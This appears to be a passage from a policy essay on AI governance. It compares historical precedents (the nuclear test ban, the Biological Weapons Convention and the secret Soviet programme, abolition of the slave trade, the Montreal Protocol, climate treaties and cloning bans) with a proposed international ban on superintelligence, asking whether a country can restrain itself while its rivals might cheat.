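The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviets did, and better equipment for detecting violations. Kennedy agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American nuclear development, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. These promises addressed the fear of a repeat of 1961, since the Americans would no longer be unprepared if the Soviets broke the agreement.

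The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September and rejected all the proposed reservations. By then more than 90 other countries had signed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963).

Khrushchev accepted a limit two years after he ended the moratorium, and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. Radioactive material from underground tests in both countries sometimes drifted across borders, which led to complaints of technical violations, but neither side secretly tested in the atmosphere.

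But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. Both countries carried out more tests after it than before, and nearly all the later tests were underground. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, in October 1964. The treaty also deepened the split between Moscow and Beijing, according to the National Security Archive (2003). The ban the senators had approved was easy to verify partly because it still allowed most of what their country wanted to do.

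### Nixon gives up biological weapons

In 1969 the United States kept a stockpile of biological weapons, mainly to deter an enemy from using such weapons first. That April the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of American policy. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) set out the choices, with arguments for and against each. The Joint Chiefs favoured keeping some ability to retaliate in kind.

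President Richard Nixon and his advisers considered the Soviet Union. CIA director Richard Helms prepared a briefing on Soviet chemical and biological warfare for the National Security Council meeting that November. Earlier in the autumn, the secretary of state had discussed with Gromyko Moscow's own proposal to ban such weapons. Both appear in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the records behind the decision.

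On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for a Soviet commitment, but he supported a British draft of an international ban and said he would ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 agreement against using gas and germs in war. State Department historians describe his decision as unilateral but meant to prepare the way for both agreements.

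The columnist Jonathan Power writes in *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* (2003) that Nixon privately believed biological weapons had little military value for the United States. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the administration, added that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. The strongest country would therefore gain most if nobody developed them, and it would be foolish to show others how well they worked.

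Nixon did not think the United States needed biological weapons, even if the Soviets kept theirs.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and both the United States and the Soviet Union joined. The US Senate approved it in December 1974, and it came into force in March 1975. But the convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

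The Soviet government greatly expanded its programme after signing. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. At its height the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove it, and outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

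The objectors' best example is the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the ban, had its scientists work on forbidden weapons for nearly two decades, and avoided any serious penalty, while the United States kept the agreement throughout. Anyone who proposes an AI treaty without strong inspection has to explain why it would not end the same way.

### Whether the violation made Nixon's decision a mistake

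The best argument that Nixon was wrong to give up biological weapons is that doing so left the United States unable to respond in kind to a biological attack. If the Soviets had attacked with smallpox in 1985, an American president would have had to choose between a nuclear strike and something much weaker, and Soviet leaders might have doubted that he would choose the nuclear strike.

The argument for keeping American biological weapons as a deterrent is not very strong, because biological retaliation would have been slow and would not have protected Americans from smallpox. Vaccines and early detection would have helped more, and the Biological Weapons Convention allowed defensive research. The Soviet programme had begun decades before the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, so American weapons had not prevented it. The Soviets never used their biological weapons against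 the United States. Nuclear deterrence may have been the reason, although nobody can prove why an attack did not happen.

Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme better. Soviet leaders had no means of checking Nixon's sincerity, and if most of them thought as Alibek did, they saw themselves as still in a race. In that case, American restraint would not have encouraged them to expand a forbidden programme in order to be the only government with such weapons.

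The American decision was therefore probably right, even though the treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union. Western governments would have made a serious mistake if they had relied on the treaty for protection, and they learned of the danger far too late to prepare well. Biopreparat shows that a rival may cheat, but a legislator who cites it has not shown that his own country would have been safer with the weapons.

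### Why the outcomes differed

| | Hydrogen bomb | Test ban | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States would give up | A weapon it thought might be decisive | Tests that most officials thought it could do without | Weapons it thought had little use |
| How it could detect cheating | By detecting a test, or possibly the late work leading to one | By detecting an explosion | With luck or a defector |
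| Its protection if the Soviets cheated | A large stock of atomic bombs | Underground tests and readiness to resume others | Nuclear weapons and defensive research |
| Soviet conduct | Built the bomb, with no pledge to break | Kept the ban | Broke the ban in secret |

The Soviet Union kept the nuclear test ban, which other countries could see it break, but violated the biological weapons ban, which nobody could check. The same government signed both treaties, though under different leaders. Two treaties are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a legislator should ask whether cheating would be visible before asking whether the rival is trustworthy. A government can still quit openly, as Khrushchev did in 1961 when he ended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. The Joint Chiefs addressed that danger by demanding that the United States stay ready to resume its own tests.

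The value of what a country would give up seems to explain American behaviour better than Soviet behaviour. The United States accepted limits on nuclear tests and biological weapons because its leaders did not expect to lose much, and it rejected a limit on the hydrogen bomb because they thought they might lose everything. A member of Congress who believes, as Ritchie Torres does, that superintelligence will make one country the superpower of the century is in McMahon's position rather than Nixon's. None of these cases shows a country giving up a weapon it considered decisive while a rival might still get it.

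Protection against cheating may also be harder to arrange for AI. A country can keep a nuclear test site ready without doing any damage, but a laboratory that stays ready to resume work on superintelligence needs researchers and chips, and keeping them busy could bring superintelligence closer. Atomic bombs protected the United States against a Soviet superbomb by deterring the people who controlled it. They could still deter a government that was building superintelligence, but they would be much less useful once that government had lost control of the system.

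People who want a ban on superintelligence often say that a government will not build something that could destroy its own country. The Soviet biological programme is the closest test of that claim here, because smallpox used as a weapon would have spread back into the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders developed it anyway. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, they lied about the cause and moved production elsewhere.

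## How the same argument fared over the slave trade, cloning and the atmosphere

British MPs used the rival-state objection against abolishing the slave trade, and American senators used it against a climate treaty. People who want to ban superintelligence often cite two cases against the objection, the treaty that protects the ozone layer and the national laws against cloning people. None of these cases involved weapons, but we can still ask whether rivals carried on in each case, what the countries that went first lost by restraining themselves, and why others eventually followed.

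### The Commons debates of 1791 and 1792

In April 1791 William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, asked the Commons to stop the import of enslaved Africans into British colonies. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson summarised the debate in his 1808 book *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition*. Sir William Yonge said he hated the trade and hoped it would end, but argued that Britain "might abandon her share of this trade, but she could not abolish it." He had some evidence. A committee of the French National Assembly had rejected abolition, France and Spain were paying bounties to slave traders, and the Dutch wanted to revive their own trade.

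Yonge also argued that abolition would make things worse for Africans, because rivals competing for Britain's share would be crueller than British traders. In Washington, Clark and Krishnamoorthi made much the same argument about AI. Lord John Russell called abolition "visionary and delusive" and said other nations would take up the trade.

William Smith answered that Britain could immediately reduce the slave trade by the full amount it bought. He found it implausible that a market could lose its largest customer without shrinking. He also expected other countries to learn from Britain that colonies could manage without new captives. The Commons rejected Wilberforce's motion by 163 votes to 88.

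Wilberforce again moved to abolish the slave trade on 2 April 1792. *The Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*, a report printed that year, begins with the many petitions for abolition that members presented. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, presented one from Edinburgh, and then proposed gradual abolition.

Prime Minister William Pitt said that people seldom stated the objection openly but that he feared it had great influence, according to a transcript of speeches by him and Wilberforce. He imagined its supporters calling themselves friends of humanity and then adding, "the French will not abolish,—the Dutch will not abolish."

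Pitt first argued on moral grounds that if the trade had even a thousandth part of the criminality he saw in it, Britain should give it up "even though it should be retained by other countries!" He thought Britain also had a duty to do its utmost to persuade the others to give it up.

He also predicted that other countries would be more likely to copy Britain because it was the most deeply involved in the trade, and that if it refused to stop, they would use its refusal as an excuse. If every nation waited for the rest, none would stop. He doubted that rivals could replace British traders anyway. France's colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had taken three-quarters of the captives that French colonies bought, and it was in revolt. Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands would need £1.5 million to £2 million to buy another 30,000 or 40,000 people. They would have to take that money out of other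 trades, which British merchants could then enter.

The Commons accepted Dundas's amendment and voted 230 to 85 for gradual abolition. It then chose 1 January 1796 as the end date, although Dundas had wanted 1800, according to a later speech reprinted in African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011). The House of Lords put off a decision, and British ships were still carrying captives long after 1796.

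### Britain stops and others continue

In February 1794 France abolished slavery itself in its colonies, mainly because of the revolt in Saint-Domingue. A British MP who relied on the French committee's report would therefore have been wrong about France within three years, and until Napoleon restored slavery in 1802.

War had weakened the objection by the time Parliament acted, because the Royal Navy had driven most French and Dutch merchant ships off the Atlantic. In 1806 Parliament banned the supply of captives to recently conquered colonies and asked the king to negotiate with foreign powers. On 24 February 1807 the Commons voted 283 to 16 to end the whole British slave trade, according to CEME's *William Wilberforce* (2024).

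British ships had carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, so Britain gave up a great deal by ending its trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape write in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that British hopes that other nations would quickly follow "were disappointed." The United States banned imports of captives in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from sailing under its flag. When one country agreed to end the trade, slavers switched to another country's flag.

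Ships carried an average of 525,000 captives across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, compared with about 771,000 in the 1790s. The trade fell by about a third on Kaufmann and Pape's figures, though they say it continued "almost unabated." Rivals seem to have taken over much of the British share, as Yonge predicted, but not all of it. Pitt was wrong about Spain and Portugal, because traders found the money and planters in Cuba and Brazil went on buying people for decades.

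Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against slavery cost it nearly 1.8 per cent of national income a year for 60 years.

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Yearly average, as a percentage of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
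| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent, and the published total of 1.78 per cent matches them only if the exports to West Africa are left out. The estimate also includes the cost of Parliament freeing the slaves in Britain's own colonies in 1833, so it overstates what Britain lost by leaving the trade.

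The navy, diplomacy and courts accounted for only a small part of what abolition cost Britain. Nearly all the rest came from giving up a business that competitors kept. Sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after abolition, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. The opponents of abolition were right that Britain would lose business to rivals by going first, but it could afford the loss and remained the world's leading industrial power.

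### How the rest of the trade ended

To end the slave trade abroad, Britain paid other governments, signed treaties with them and sometimes attacked them, rather than relying on its own example. In 1817 Spain accepted £400,000 and promised to end its slave trade by 1820, but Cuba, a Spanish colony, did not enforce a ban until 1867.

The law of the sea protected foreign merchant ships, so the Royal Navy needed other countries' permission to search them. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, the legal scholar Jenny Martinez calls treaties a "lynchpin" of the effort to suppress the slave trade and notes that international courts enforced some of them. Kaufmann and Pape give more weight to British pressure. They point out that Britain never obtained search agreements with every maritime nation, so a slave ship could usually sail under a flag that protected it.

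Treaties against the slave trade gave the British navy legal powers it could not otherwise have had, but Spain's signature had little effect while Spain was unwilling to comply. Brazil enforced its own ban in 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours to seize slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest.

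Many French and American observers thought Britain's patrols were a pretext for controlling the seas, much as China's commerce ministry now sees Amodei's plan as a bid for technological dominance. The dispute over searches forced Britain to suspend its agreement with France in 1845, and the campaign against the trade led to war scares with the United States and Spain. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly from disease. A government that wanted to stop superintelligence in the same way would have to use force against a nuclear-armed China, as Britain did against Brazil.

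Britain persisted even though supporters of abolition knew it would cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Kaufmann and Pape say later research has discredited the older view that abolition cost little because West Indian slavery was already in decline. In 1850 the Commons defeated a motion to withdraw the West African patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on an economics blog, describes a study in which Gwee and Tan examined such votes and found that principle explained support for the patrols better than anything else.

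Kaufmann and Pape trace that principle to Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a corruption that endangered England's soul. Their opposition to slavery did not depend on France's agreement. These voters never formed a majority, but at several points they held the balance between the main parties. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that a lack of foreign help can strengthen a country's resolve, because people ask whether they are setting an example to the world instead of whether they are doing more than their share.

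### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but the main European producers largely kept producing CFCs. American manufacturers then argued that more rules at home would only help foreign competitors.

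By 1986 American CFC manufacturers supported an international limit, partly because it would also bind their competitors. The earlier American restrictions had not persuaded most of Europe to follow, but they had given American companies a reason to want a treaty.

Leahy told Canadian MPs that the Cold War rivals had signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to "prohibit and phase out CFCs," according to openparliament.ca. Both did sign, but the original text only required richer countries to halve their use by 1999. It also let the Soviet Union finish some factories it was already building. Governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate CFCs, when the science was clearer and substitutes were closer to ready.

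To deal with holdouts, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so no country had to cut alone. Members then had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that these trade measures turned the decision to join into an assurance game, in which each remaining country did better inside the treaty than outside it once enough others had joined.

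The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for new equipment. China and India had held out for such help, and both joined after richer countries agreed to it. A similar offer over superintelligence might include a share of the medicines and other benefits that safer AI produces, though this would be less attractive to a government that wants AI for its army.

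The United States had a strong reason to cut CFCs even if other countries did not. In a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited an official American estimate that acting alone would bring the country benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If other countries cut too, the benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion. By this estimate, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it gained by cutting whatever other countries did.

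Some companies later cheated. By 2010 the treaty had ended nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, reported in *Nature* that emissions had been rising since about 2012. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Environmental investigators had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheap.

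The Chinese government began inspecting factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen to about their earlier level. The evidence suggested that companies had broken Chinese law, not that the state had run a secret programme. The case is encouraging because foreign scientists detected the violation without entering China, and the government then acted to stop it.

But the first report came about six years after the increase began. That delay may set back the ozone layer's recovery slightly, whereas in Gan's model of an AI pause, a secret project would catch up in a year or less. A training run also releases no gas that a station in another country could identify.

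### The Byrd–Hagel resolution and climate policy

In 1988 the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0, although the treaty gave poorer countries more time to comply. Senators took a harder line on greenhouse gases on 25 July 1997, when they voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. They opposed signing any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions unless it also set specific, scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period. They also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

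The Senate's nonbinding resolution made American limits conditional on new limits for developing countries, though it did not demand equal cuts. But negotiators had already agreed in 1995 that the next treaty would set no new limits for those countries, and the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set none. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption of China and India.

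Canada ratified Kyoto but announced its withdrawal in 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said the treaty could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Canada was using the American refusal to justify its own, as Pitt had said other countries would do if Britain kept the slave trade.

The senators were right that China's emissions would grow. Those emissions more than tripled between 1997 and 2023, by which time they made up about a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A treaty that bound only rich countries could not have solved the problem. American cuts could still have helped, since every tonne kept out of the air reduces warming a little, whatever other countries emit.

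Other countries went ahead with limits anyway. By 2023 the European Union had cut its net emissions 37 per cent from their 1990 level. Studies of its carbon market have found little evidence so far that factories moved abroad to escape it, though the EU gave many of them free permits to stop them from leaving. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imported steel, cement and several other goods. China extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and the coming European charge may have been one reason.

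Going first had its largest effect by making clean energy cheaper. In 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a market for panels when they were very expensive. Manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and prices fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. China installed roughly 277 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. It did so mainly because solar power had become cheap and Chinese companies made the panels, not because Germany had set a moral example.

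Chinese competitors undercut German solar panel makers, several of which went bankrupt. Germany helped its rivals cut emissions but lost much of the industry to them, the kind of loss that Cruz and Clark warned America might suffer in AI.

To achieve in AI what Germany achieved, a country would have to make the safer choice cheaper. Better methods for controlling AI could do this if companies wanted to use them, and so could useful specialised systems. A ban alone doesn't give a rival a cheaper alternative to superintelligence.

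### The cloning bans

Miotti gave Canadian MPs a more hopeful precedent: the bans on human reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby that is a genetic copy of an existing person. According to the House of Commons transcript, he said that Japan and the United Kingdom banned it after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and that "scores of other countries quickly followed suit."

Japan passed a law in 2000 that forbids placing a cloned human embryo in a womb, and Britain passed a similar law in December 2001. Both set a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. Britain acted within weeks of a court ruling that its existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, so its immediate motive was to close a gap in its own law. Both countries continued to allow some research on cloned embryos.

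But Germany had acted before either country, making it a crime in 1990 to clone human embryos, six years before Dolly's birth. In January 1998, 19 European countries signed a Council of Europe protocol against cloning people. Britain did not sign the protocol, which took effect in March 2001, before Britain had passed its own law.

Dozens of countries now ban reproductive cloning, including Canada since 2004. Bans did spread as Miotti described, but it's hard to credit Japan and Britain for that. Most legislators were reacting to Dolly, and they would probably have disliked cloning people whatever Japan and Britain did. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning, because members of Congress could not agree whether to also ban research on cloned embryos.

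Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a convention against it. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the convention also ban the cloning of embryos for research, and this disagreement prevented a binding treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

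A General Assembly declaration is a recommendation, so no state had to obey it. Britain and China voted against it and made clear that they would continue to allow research. Governments agreed on the most serious case but lost the chance of a binding ban by trying to cover a disputed one as well. This is a warning for Sanders and Casar, whose proposal would pause all advanced AI to prevent superintelligence.

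Chinese scientists have since tested the taboo on human cloning. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced that it had cloned two monkeys using the method that produced Dolly the sheep. This suggested that cloning a person had become more feasible, though nobody is known to have done it.

In November of the same year, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. This crossed a line similar to the one against cloning. Chinese health ministry rules already forbade it, but they did not stop him, and officials announced no violation before the girls were born. A small team can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory, which makes this work much easier to hide than a large data centre.

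A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years in the most serious cases. The government punished one of its own scientists and strengthened a weak rule after an embarrassing incident, which gives some support to Tessari L'Allié's hope that a crisis could make Beijing accept limits on AI.

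The support from cloning is limited because a cloned baby gives a government no power over its rivals. Cloning is also unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. So China, Japan and Britain gave up almost nothing by banning the cloning of people.

### Refusing to take part and setting an example

Pitt thought Britain should leave the slave trade even if France kept it, so his moral argument did not depend on his prediction about Spain and Portugal. Someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with everyone's life can make the same argument about superintelligence, and no evidence about China would refute it.

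A country that left the slave trade could spare people even if other countries stayed in it. Any captive whom British traders did not buy escaped the voyage unless someone else did. Closing a CFC factory also helps, even if others stay open. Superintelligence is different because, on Leahy's account, one project anywhere is enough to kill everyone, so an American refusal would spare nobody if China succeeded.

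Refusing could also put more at risk. The Sheffield cutlers risked some of their income, and Britain had the strongest navy in the world to protect it if abolition enriched its rivals. A legislator who believes that China could use superintelligence to rule his country thinks refusing would risk its independence. He may still decide that refusing is right, but he can't cite the cutlers as people who made the same sacrifice.

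The prediction that other countries will follow has been most accurate when following required little sacrifice. Countries copied one another's cloning bans because they gave up almost nothing by doing so, and they bought solar panels once the panels were cheap. They gave up CFCs when substitutes were available and staying outside the treaty meant losing trade. Brazil wanted to keep buying enslaved people, but the Royal Navy forced it to stop.

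A Canadian ban on superintelligence could therefore spread quickly among countries that have no laboratory close to building it. That would be only weak evidence that the United States and China would agree to one, because they would have to give up something they value.
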